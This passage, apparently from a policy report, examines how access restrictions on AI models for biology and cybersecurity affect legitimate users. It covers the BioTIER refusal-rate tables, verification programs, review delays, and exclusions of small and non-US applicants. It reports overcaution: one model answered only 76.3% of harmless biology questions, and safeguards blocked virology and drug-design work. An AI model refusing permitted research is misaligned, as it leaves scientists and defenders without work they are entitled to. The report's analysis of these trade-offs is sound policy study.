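The BioTIER tests are close to a before-and-after study of tightening access. Marshall and colleagues put the same questions to four leading models in the spring and again on July 2, together with 144 harmless biology questions. Between the two rounds, Google appears to have added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

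| Model | Risky questions refused, first test | Risky questions refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

For all four models, the share of harmless questions answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google's change therefore blocked many more risky questions with almost no effect on ordinary users. The test is weak evidence of the effect on specialists, however, because many of the questions classed as risky come up in legitimate research. Marshall and colleagues recommend giving verified scientists answers to 149 of the 398.

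The last step towards refusing everything risky seems to block more harmless questions than earlier steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered over 98%. Its mistakes were concentrated in harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, so they probably most affected people who study infectious disease or biosecurity.

### Research that is still blocked

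After the August update, Fable still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it was unsuitable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic gives two examples of why legitimate research is hard to separate from dangerous research. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the virus it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a component of snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

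In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists but limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models. They may lose little on some tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted model scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, compared with 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The difference was larger in rediscovering known software flaws, at 89.6% to 81.3%. An unverified user would get less from Opus 5.5 than it achieved in these tests, because its safeguards would be on.

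Biologists can now apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, by contrast, was open only to selected institutions that had service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A scientist at a small university without a service agreement could face that friction and have no way to apply to the program.

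### Delays use up the head start

High demand is already pushing reviews for Red Team Access past Anthropic's two-week target. An approved testing firm that wants to serve clients must apply again, which takes about another week. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five business days after approval.

A firm that meets every target would therefore spend about three weeks getting permission to use Red Team Access for a client. If open-weight models are six and a half months behind, three weeks is roughly a tenth of the defenders' head start. Anthropic reduces the effect of this delay by giving applicants a lower tier, if they qualify for it, while it considers them for the higher one.

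Verification helps incident responders only if they complete it before an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, so even the two-day review for Defense Access would have been too slow for staff who had not already applied. Anthropic warns that even after approval, its safeguards may block permitted work at every tier.

The published figures don't show how much access helps legitimate users. Anthropic could measure this by admitting equally qualified applicants from the queue in random order. It could then compare how many flaws the early group and the waiting group fixed, much as the state comparisons measured the effects of drug rules. Measuring misuse this way would be harder because there would probably be too few cases.

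### Who cannot get in

Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, so even a highly skilled independent researcher may use Mythos only to confirm that a flaw is real, not to develop an exploit. The restriction has a reasonable basis, because an independent researcher has no employer to supervise the work or answer for it.

Anthropic's proof requirements for Red Team Access also exclude some small firms. A one-person consultancy or a firm founded six months ago would not qualify without an accreditation or similar proof. A start-up cannot use this access to build a security assistant that its customers prompt themselves.

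Applicants outside the United States have faced the most abrupt exclusions. Before June, Anthropic had been extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. When the US government lifted its June ban on foreign nationals, Anthropic prepared to restore Fable 5 worldwide (DIGIT, 2026), but Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organizations. Mythos 5.1 launched in September for US organizations only.

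The cyber program's October rules do not require applicants to be American. But the US government has a role in Specialized Access and the life sciences program, so access for a hospital in Germany or a power company in Japan may still depend partly on that government's decisions. If the hospital or company is refused, its security staff can still use the same open-weight models as an attacker, but they lose the head start that restricting access was supposed to give defenders.
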